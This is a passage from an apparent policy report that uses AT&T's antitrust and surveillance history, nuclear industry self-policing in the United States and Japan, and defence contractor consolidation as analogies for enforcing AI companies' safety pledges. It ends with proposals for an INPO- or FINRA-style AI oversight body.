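| 1914 | 23 | 2 |
| 1915 | 34 | 15 |
| 1916 | 31 | 16 |
| 1917 | 132 | 10 |
| 1918 | 104 | 112 |
| 1919 | 57 | 70 |
| 1920 | 41 | 8 |
| 1921 | 157 | 44 |

AT&T's purchases had already fallen by 86% in 1913, and Kingsbury did not write his letter until late December, so the low purchases of the next three years may not have resulted from his promise. Mueller cites a Bell memo from March 1913 listing 29 purchases in three states that the company had postponed or abandoned because of a letter Vail wrote in August 1912. The threat of prosecution had probably curbed AT&T's purchases before it promised anything. The rise in purchases in 1917 also doesn't prove that AT&T broke its promise, since it remained free to buy companies that did not compete with it. Sales matched purchases only in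 1918 and 1919, and the government ran the telephone system for half of that time.

### Who wanted the promise relaxed

The public wanted the mergers too, so this was not simply regulatory capture. Customers were tired of paying for two telephones, and many independents wanted to sell. In 1917 Kentucky's voters approved a constitutional amendment allowing telephone mergers, with 63% in favour. Little opposition appeared. Mueller argues that the state and federal governments had all the powers they needed to prevent a monopoly, and that any well-organised opposition could have stopped the Justice Department from waiving the Commitment.

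AT&T had helped bring this about. Under Vail it dropped its hostility to regulation, sent consultants to advise legislators and kept in regular contact with the commissions' staff. It also expected to raise prices once the competition was gone, a motive its customers did not share. Both AT&T and the public wanted a waiver, and the record does not show whether the company's influence or the public's wishes mattered more.

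The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let competing telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval, and officials treated the Commitment's limit on purchases as no longer in force. Between 1921 and 1934, the ICC approved 271 of the 274 purchases submitted to it. Over those years AT&T bought about 1.1 million telephones from other companies and sold about 150,000. Bell's share of American telephones rose from roughly half in 1907 to 64% in 1921 and 83% by 1939.

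### The Pentagon's supplier

In 1949 the Justice Department sued again, this time to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. That year President Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the country's nuclear weapons. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, agreed to do it without profit. He also pointed out to the Atomic Energy Commission that the lawsuit would break up the organisation that made AT&T suitable for the job.

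The Defense Department took up this argument. In 1952, during the Korean War, it asked the Justice Department to postpone the case. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that splitting off Western Electric would harm national security. Congressional investigators later found that AT&T had helped draft the letter. They also found that Brownell had met AT&T's general counsel at a resort in West Virginia and suggested that the company look for practices it could give up without real injury to its business.

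The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, except for government work. The House antitrust subcommittee, led by Emanuel Celler, investigated the settlement and in 1959 called the decree "devoid of merit". This was too harsh, because the patent licences were valuable to other firms and the limits kept AT&T out of the computer business for decades. But the subcommittee was right that the government had dropped its main demand, and that the Pentagon had used its influence on AT&T's behalf. AT&T's executives didn't have to threaten anything, because the company's existing work on missiles and warheads gave it leverage.

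### How the break-up survived the Pentagon's objections

The Justice Department sued AT&T a third time in 1974, accusing it of using its control of local lines to keep out competitors such as the long-distance company MCI. The Pentagon again objected, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that the military needed one integrated network. The Commerce Secretary also wanted it dropped.

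This time the case went on. The Attorney General had stepped aside because he had been a director of a Bell company, which left the decision to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division. Baxter said he would litigate the case "to the eyeballs", and President Reagan did not order him to stop. Judge Harold Greene refused the department's request to suspend the trial so that Congress could consider legislation. In September 1981 he also refused to dismiss the case, saying the evidence so far pointed to repeated violations of the law.

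AT&T settled in January 1982. It agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional firms on 1 January 1984, and the government lifted the 1956 limits on its other business. Greene insisted on changes before he approved the deal. As a concession to the Pentagon, the decree required the new regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

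AT&T was at least as important to the military in 1981 as in 1953, so dependence alone cannot explain the different results. By 1981 AT&T had commercial rivals eager to supply evidence, and a judge had already heard months of testimony. Luck also played a part, since an Attorney General with no conflict of interest might have listened to Weinberger, and a less stubborn antitrust chief might have settled for less. The break-up enforced antitrust law, not the 1913 letter, which had lapsed sixty years earlier. But it shows that a government can punish a firm its military wants to protect, as long as the officials in charge of the case do not need the firm themselves.

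### Private calls after September 2001

The telephone companies' duty to keep calls private was stronger than a safety pledge, because federal law required it and let customers sue over a breach. Congress had tightened the rules in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally required a special court's approval for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. It did so partly because telegraph companies, including Western Union, had secretly given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors for thirty years. The companies had worried about breaking the law, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them they would not be prosecuted, but only while the Truman administration was in office.

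After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without a warrant. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005 and reported that telephone companies had helped the agency tap into a large share of their telephone and email traffic. For four years, customers had no way to see a breach of the companies' promises, and the NSA, which could see it, had asked for it.

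Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied the most detailed public evidence. He had worked at the company's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where he learned of a locked room, 641A, that only people with NSA clearance could enter. Company documents showed that a device called a splitter copied the light signals in AT&T's fibre-optic cables and sent the copy to that room. Klein took the documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in January 2006. His evidence supported the claim that AT&T had handed over the data, but he could not say what the NSA did with it or how much of it anyone read.

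### Qwest's refusal

USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA had asked the large telephone companies for their customers' call records, and that one of them, Qwest, had refused because it doubted that this was legal without a court order. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time of the request, confirmed that Nacchio had turned it down after learning that the government had no warrant.

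Qwest's refusal is fairly well supported, but it is much less certain that the NSA retaliated. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling shares in early 2001 while he knew that Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. In court papers that became public later that year, he claimed that he had expected lucrative secret contracts and that the NSA withheld them after he rejected a proposal at a meeting in February 2001. If so, the retaliation began before the September attacks and concerned an earlier request. The claim rests mainly on the word of Nacchio, who had an obvious reason to make it because he was trying to avoid prison. The jury never heard it, and much of the evidence was classified.

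Qwest's refusal is the closest telephone precedent for Anthropic's later refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance. Qwest's case suggests that one firm could keep its promise but that this would not protect the public, because its competitors carried most of the calls.

### Hepting and the immunity law

In January 2006 EFF sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. One of the laws they relied on set minimum damages of $1,000 a person, so a class of ten million customers could have claimed $10 billion.

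The government joined the case in May and asked the court to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege, which lets officials keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. On 20 July, Judge Vaughn Walker rejected both the government's motion and AT&T's (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Hepting v. AT&T*). *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case* (Aftergood, 2006) described this as a rare defeat for such a claim. Walker reasoned that the government and AT&T had already disclosed too much for the general subject to count as secret. Five days later, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit over call records because nobody had officially confirmed or denied that programme. The two rulings suggest that a court can independently check secret conduct only after somebody has exposed it, and perhaps only after officials have admitted it.

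Congress removed the penalty before the case reached trial. Section 802 of the FISA Amendments Act of 2008 barred civil suits against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certified that certain conditions applied, according to JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011). One condition covered help with counter-terrorism surveillance that the president had authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, if officials had told the company in writing that it was lawful. Another covered companies that had not helped at all, so a certification did not have to reveal whether a company had taken part. Attorney General Michael Mukasey promptly filed certifications, some classified, according to ZwillGen's *Telecoms Celebrate New Year with End to TSP Lawsuits*. Walker dismissed the suits in 2009.

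The customers appealed in 33 cases, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011). The customers had argued that Congress gave the Attorney General too much discretion and interfered with the courts. The judges answered that the law gave him an adequate principle to follow, protecting intelligence, and that courts still reviewed his certifications. Willamette Law Online (2011) notes that this review was deferential. EFF observed that the ruling relied in part on customers' remaining right to sue the government.

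That right did little for customers. On the same day, the court revived *Jewel v. NSA*, a suit against the government over the same surveillance, but Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) noted that the Justice Department could still invoke the state secrets privilege. The department did so, and the customers lost in 2019 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2022.

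The government partly enforced AT&T's promise to regulators, which it wanted kept, and cancelled liability for breaking the promise to customers, which it did not. The two waivers worked differently. Competitors and city governments could see AT&T buying an exchange, but the Justice Department alone decided whether to object, so officials could relax the Commitment case by case. Customers could not see the surveillance, but once they knew of it they could sue without any agency's permission. The government therefore needed an act of Congress to release the companies from liability. The customers' right to sue did not save the promise, but it forced politicians to vote openly for the waiver after a long public argument.

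### Did the companies reasonably trust the government?

Defenders of immunity say the companies did what responsible citizens would do. The country had just been attacked, officials told them the programme was lawful, and they could not inspect the classified legal reasoning. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted this view in its October 2007 report. It found that the companies had received regular letters saying the president had authorised the programme, and it concluded that they had acted in good faith. It also argued persuasively that the companies were in an unfair position, because the government's claim of secrecy prevented them from showing a court the letters that might have cleared them.

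The same report gives a reason for doubt. All the letters but one stated that the Attorney General had found the programme lawful. The other, which covered less than sixty days, cited the president's counsel instead. A careful company lawyer should have asked why that letter did not cite the Attorney General. Since 1978, the law had also specified the paperwork that would protect companies, either a court order or a written certification that the law required no warrant. In a 2006 passage that Network Computing's *Judge Denies Request To Throw Out AT&T Spy Suit* quotes, Walker wrote that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged domestic dragnet was legal. He was assuming that the customers' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so this was not a finding about what AT&T had done. Qwest's refusal also suggests that a company could recognise the legal problem at the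 time.

The companies may well have been sincere, which affects how much blame they deserve but does not make their promise to customers any more reliable. A company that hands over calls whenever officials assure it that this is legal in effect lets the government waive the promise, and customers have to hope the officials are right.

Congress could have protected the companies without ending the lawsuits. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant in the companies' place, which would have spared the companies any damages. The government might still have won by pleading state secrets. The Senate rejected the proposal in February 2008.

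## Nuclear power: industry self-policing in the United States and Japan

A nuclear operator's safety promise resembles an AI firm's safety pledge more closely than AT&T's promises did, because breaking it can harm people who never dealt with the company. The United States and Japan both built their nuclear industries through close partnerships between utilities and the state, and in both countries the utilities set up organizations to inspect one another's plants. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. In March 2011, three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner had calculated three years earlier that a tsunami could flood it.

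### One agency to promote and to regulate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, the task of both encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Utilities hesitated to build reactors because a bad accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant.

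Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to buy all the private insurance they could get, and the government promised another $500 million. The Act capped victims' total claims at the sum of the two, $560 million, or about 8% of the worst case. This reduced L, the firm's loss in the earlier inequality, before anyone had broken a promise. Operators still had some reason to be careful, because they would lose their own plant in an accident.

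In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a charge on the whole industry. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, and the combined cover is now roughly $16 billion. Reddy, who blogs about AI liability, argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that operators created no effective system for checking one another until after a major accident.

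Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954, and *Uranium Triangle* (2022) concludes that this loss probably made American plants safer. But in 1979 a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

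### How INPO works

That commission was investigating the accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio where operators at first made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the crew in Pennsylvania. The commission concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own standards, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

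INPO is small for what it does. It has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). In 1991 it evaluated plants about every 17 months. The interval had grown to 24 months by the time the Oil & Gas Journal published *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, which counted 104 reactors under 26 utilities.

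For each evaluation, INPO sends a team that includes people from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews, look for weaknesses in how managers run the site, and present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO then rates the plant, in the 1980s on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It publishes neither the rating nor the report. The legal scholar Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a private annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how all the plants had scored, so the head of a bad plant had to sit among people who thought he might cause them to lose their own reactors.

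A plant's INPO rating could also cost its utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of interrupted supply. Trout reports that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections influence the premium. Insurance alone had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, where a pool of commercial insurers already covered the plant's liability to the public.

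Rees's title refers to the utilities' realisation after 1979 that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Suppose that fifty utilities would each lose $1 billion if one of them had a serious accident, because the public would turn against every reactor. A repair that costs $30 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% saves its owner only $10 million on average, so a selfish owner won't make it. But it saves the fifty together $500 million. The other forty-nine therefore have good reason to force the repair, if they can find out that the plant needs it.

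Only the NRC, not INPO, can fine a utility or close a plant. GAO found that the two bodies remained somewhat separate. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations and make sure that the utility had reported any significant problem to the NRC, but they could not keep the evaluations or base enforcement on them.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, and told its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what followed in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

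The next evaluation, a year later, gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate met him privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors, according to the agency's records. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive that November. The company drew up improvement programmes in 1985 and 1986, and INPO raised the plant's rating by one grade.

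Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the report of operators asleep on duty to 24 March 1987. Seven days later, on 31 March, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running. INPO had by then been warning the company for 27 months.

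Witnesses told the company's own investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one described finding everyone there asleep. The company's first recovery plan, in August 1987, dealt mainly with the plant and its operators. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In September, INPO again gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating. When INPO's team presented more bad findings in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

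In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate went over the chief executive's head. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed corporate management, and asked the company to send copies to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and NEIL. Austin did so on 29 January, adding that he thought the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He and the chief executive, James Everett, both gave up their posts within months. Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO got the two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC, though INPO had openly asked the company to pass on this letter.

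The NRC later wrote that the company had not acknowledged the depth of its problems until the NRC and other outside organisations prodded it, and that it produced a comprehensive plan only in April 1988. That summer, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recommended action against the operators as well as the company. The company's fine was $1.25 million, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Losing the output of two reactors for more than two years cost it far more. One stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

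INPO saw the trouble early but couldn't make the company fix it, and neither could the NRC with private meetings and a small fine. INPO's criticism became dangerous to the executives only after the engineers' report led the NRC to use its strongest power. INPO still made a difference after the shutdown by demanding a change of management that Pate thought the NRC might not require.

Staff at Peach Bottom were found sleeping on duty again in 2007, this time security guards. The NRC received allegations in March and referred them to the plant's new owner, which could not confirm them. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep, and a New York television station broadcast the video that September. INPO and the NRC were both well established by then, but the breach was not proved until the guard filmed it.

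### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year around 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that modelled the effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1998 and attributed part of this improvement to it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also ordered extensive changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. There was no similar American industry that the NRC regulated without INPO, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

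Rees credited INPO with a real change in the industry's standards but thought the change depended on unusual conditions. There were only a few dozen utilities, and they rarely competed for customers, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. Many of INPO's leaders came from the navy's nuclear programme and brought its strict professional standards. INPO could also rely on the threat of the NRC, the "gorilla in the closet", and seldom had to mention it.

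The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. The American Petroleum Institute set standards for the oil industry but also lobbied for it, and spent years resisting a rule that would have made every offshore operator adopt a full safety management system. INPO is less involved in politics, but it has not avoided it entirely. In the 1990s it accused NRC staff of interfering in how plants were managed, and the NRC's chairman ordered an inquiry, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

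Critics of INPO most often complain about its secrecy. Tom Walsh, who co-chaired a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One, objected that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog and removed the public scrutiny the law guaranteed. GAO found some evidence for this. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities in private. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so perhaps one warning in sixteen was never published as a notice. When a campaign group sued for INPO reports in the NRC's files, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them secret.

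INPO's defenders reply that people speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. That is plausible, and public ratings would also have given utilities a reason to dispute their grades. But because of this confidentiality, outsiders can't tell whether INPO's standards have slipped or whether a utility has ignored INPO, as Philadelphia Electric did for years.

In 1991, GAO found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it noted that the NRC had cut one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has similarly justified more recent plans for fewer inspections partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If INPO works because utilities fear the NRC, this reasoning is dangerous, because weakening the NRC would eventually weaken INPO.

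The NRC itself gave way to a plant owner at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning of Three Mile Island. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that the owner could check for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the owner's finances. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so separating regulation from promotion reduces the temptation to grant such delays but does not remove it.

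AI has added to the pressure on the NRC. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity, together with talk of an arms race, is weakening nuclear regulators' independence. Nuclear start-ups are also mostly staying out of INPO. According to Camacho, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said it was too early to decide, which is fair for a company that has only designs. But an accident at a start-up could hurt every utility that pays for INPO.

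### Japan's falsified records

Japan kept nuclear promotion and regulation together for much longer than the United States did. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 it also housed the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Officials moved between the two sides of the ministry, and METI later counted 68 former officials who had taken jobs at power companies over fifty years. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission could advise NISA but had no power to close a plant.

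In mid-2000, Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric, wrote to METI's predecessor that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden damage to a steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials asked TEPCO to investigate and gave the company information that identified him. TEPCO denied the problem, and NISA did not tell the public until August 2002. By then, investigators suspected false records in 29 cases at three plants.

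TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Many of the hidden cracks posed little immediate danger, and Japanese rules had unrealistically required old parts to stay as good as new. But TEPCO had also rigged a leak test on one reactor's containment, which is much harder to excuse. Despite the scandal, NISA stayed inside METI.

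Japan's utilities copied INPO in 2005 by setting up the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which sent teams to review members' plants. Because Japan also had peer inspection, it is hard to argue that peer inspection alone kept American reactors safe.

### TEPCO's tsunami estimates

In 2002 TEPCO estimated that the highest tsunami likely to reach Fukushima Daiichi was 5.7 metres. That July a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers recalculated the tsunami height at the plant based on this warning and got 15.7 metres. The reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above sea level. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method before TEPCO built any defences.

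The panel's forecast was uncertain and a sea wall would have been expensive, so TEPCO had some reason to ask for more research. But it took no interim precautions, such as moving emergency generators uphill or making rooms watertight. In 2009 it gave NISA a lower estimate of around 9 metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869, and NISA ordered no work. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to NISA on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all its power.

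Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, who depended on the companies' expertise. In the early 1990s, for example, the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked operators to help write the justification for not planning for a long loss of power like the one in 2011.

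The commission also explained why both officials and companies resisted stricter rules. A new standard would imply that existing plants were unsafe, and opponents could use it in court to close them. Regulators would also look foolish, because they had told the public for years that the plants were safe. Each reassurance therefore made later warnings harder to accept, even for officials who weren't hoping to work for a utility.

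Kurokawa's preface to the English version blamed Japanese culture, including deference to authority. Critics objected that this excused the individuals involved. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast, partly supports their objection. Tohoku Electric had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of the company's engineers insisted on a high site, and it shut down safely when a tsunami of about 13 metres hit. Tohoku Electric had the same national culture and weak regulator as TEPCO, so neither made the disaster inevitable, although they left safety to each company's judgement.

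TEPCO executives faced few lasting personal penalties. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025. Also in 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former executives, including Muto, in a separate criminal case.

### The regulator since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission outside METI. The NRA can require old plants to meet new standards, and every reactor had to pass a fresh review before restarting. The utilities also replaced their peer-review body with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute.

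The NRA has blocked reactor restarts that the government and the utilities wanted. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures that included an employee using a colleague's pass to enter the control room. It lifted the ban in December 2023, and TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026. In 2024 the NRA rejected a restart outright for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

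In 2025, the NRA also treated an informant much better than NISA had. After an outside tip that February, it investigated whether Chubu Electric had manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The company admitted in January 2026 that it might have done so, and the NRA halted its review of the plant. But the data had already misled the NRA's experts, so the new regulator still needed an informant with inside knowledge.

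The government has meanwhile taken back some control from the NRA. It wanted reactors to run longer, and a 2023 law moved the limit on their working life from the NRA's rules to METI's. One of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the change. NRA staff had also discussed it privately with METI before the commissioners considered it, the sort of contact the 2012 reform was supposed to end.

### What differed between the two countries

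| | Peach Bottom, 1984–88 | TEPCO's records, 2000–02 | TEPCO's tsunami estimate, 2008–11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could see the breach | INPO, engineers on site, then the NRC | An inspector, then the ministry | TEPCO's staff |
| Who could punish it | The NRC, by closing the plant | The ministry that promoted nuclear power | The same ministry, had it known |
| Who could waive the punishment | The NRC | The same ministry | The same ministry |
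| What the state wanted | Safe plants and no second Three Mile Island | More nuclear power and public calm | More nuclear power and no lawsuits |
| Time from warning to action | One week from the engineers' tip | About two years | No action before the accident |

Compensation law can't explain the difference, because Japan's was stricter on paper. Japanese operators had faced unlimited liability since 1961, while American operators' liability was capped. Unlimited liability does little to deter a company that expects the state to rescue it, and the Japanese government did take control of TEPCO in 2012 to keep it in business.

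Shared loss is a better explanation, but it depends on utilities expecting that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. American utilities learned to expect this from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although it killed nobody. Japanese utilities faced the same risk but did not learn it from the fatal accidents at a fuel plant in 1999 and the Mihama power station in 2004, because most of the industry kept running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors, and none of them ran for almost two years from September 2013.

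The two countries also treated informants very differently. Since 1978, American law had barred nuclear employers from punishing workers who took safety concerns to the NRC. The General Electric engineers went to an agency that was not responsible for the industry's growth, and it acted at once. Sugaoka complained to the ministry that promoted the industry, and his complaint reached the company he was accusing. A separate regulator and protection for informants therefore work much better together than either does alone.

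Two countries are a small sample, and Japan's coast is far more dangerous than most American sites. A tsunami like the one in 2011 might have disabled some American plants too. The two whistleblower cases are a fairer comparison because geography did not affect them.

### An INPO for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are generally optimistic about borrowing from domestic nuclear safety rules. Trout makes the most detailed case for copying INPO. He thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could be the beginning of an AI equivalent, though it has "a very long way to go". He would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual insurer that could also inspect them. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*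 (2024), he had already proposed limited but strict liability for AI developers, based on the nuclear model. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but his argument can be assessed separately from that interest.

The proposals that have reached the White House are modeled on financial regulation instead. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. He wanted the body running by the end of the year, with developers at first volunteering their models for testing up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Testing would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S.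 Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). This requirement would be much stronger than the firms' promise to hire auditors.

AI firms share losses less than nuclear utilities do, because they compete for customers. A household in Philadelphia could not switch electricity companies, but an AI developer's customers can move to a rival. In the earlier example, one plant's accident would cost each of the other forty-nine utilities $1 billion. If the accident also brought each of them $1 billion of the careless firm's business, they would have no financial reason to prevent it.

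Events in 2026 suggest that AI firms share some losses. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. One firm's release thus led to restrictions on its rival. But informal negotiations soon ended both restrictions, which may have taught the firms that they can negotiate their way out of them.

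AI also lacks an equivalent of the NRC. Thomas would build one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. He concedes that the department traditionally promotes industry, so this would partly recreate the AEC. He also notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and concludes that independence has to come from the private body's own board, where outsiders should outnumber industry members. A good board could resist capture by the firms, but at Peach Bottom a private body with high standards had little effect until a government agency closed the plant.

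The largest gap between INPO's inspections and outside testing of AI models may be access. INPO's teams watch people at work and question managers, and they return even when the plant is doing nothing new. Nguyen and colleagues write that outside testers see AI models only at the company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Testing a model before release also reveals little about how the company behaves, just as testing Peach Bottom's reactors would not have revealed that their operators were asleep. Nguyen and colleagues want access to models that companies use only internally, and agreements lasting several years so that a company can't quietly withdraw. They also warn that there is no settled science of testing AI, whereas INPO could at least count emergency shutdowns.

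Protection for informants is the easiest condition to meet because it requires no new science or agreement between rivals. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. The Peach Bottom engineers could also report to an agency with the power to shut the plant within days. An AI employee who reports a broken pledge may reach officials who have no power to act on it, or whose department buys the company's models.

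## Defence and aerospace: penalties on suppliers the state cannot replace

When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, customers could get electricity from other plants. The Pentagon often has no such alternative. It can bar a company from new contracts for misconduct, but for many weapons only two or three companies could do the work. Boeing is the best-documented example because it makes both fighters and airliners. It admitted in 2021 that its employees had deceived a safety regulator, and the Justice Department later found that it had broken the agreement that spared it a trial, but Boeing still avoided a conviction.

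### From 51 contractors to five

Prime contractors deal with the Pentagon directly and manage the other suppliers. The number of American aerospace and defence primes fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The figures come from the Pentagon's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), which also counts the makers of particular products. The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three, and satellites from eight to four, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022).

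The government helped reduce the number of suppliers. Defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, and in 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives over dinner that he expected many of their companies to disappear. The Pentagon then reimbursed merging contractors for some of the cost of combining. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* explains that new rivals have rarely replaced the lost ones, partly because a shipyard can cost billions of dollars and the contracting rules take years to master. Officials have since become warier of mergers. In 2022 Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it.

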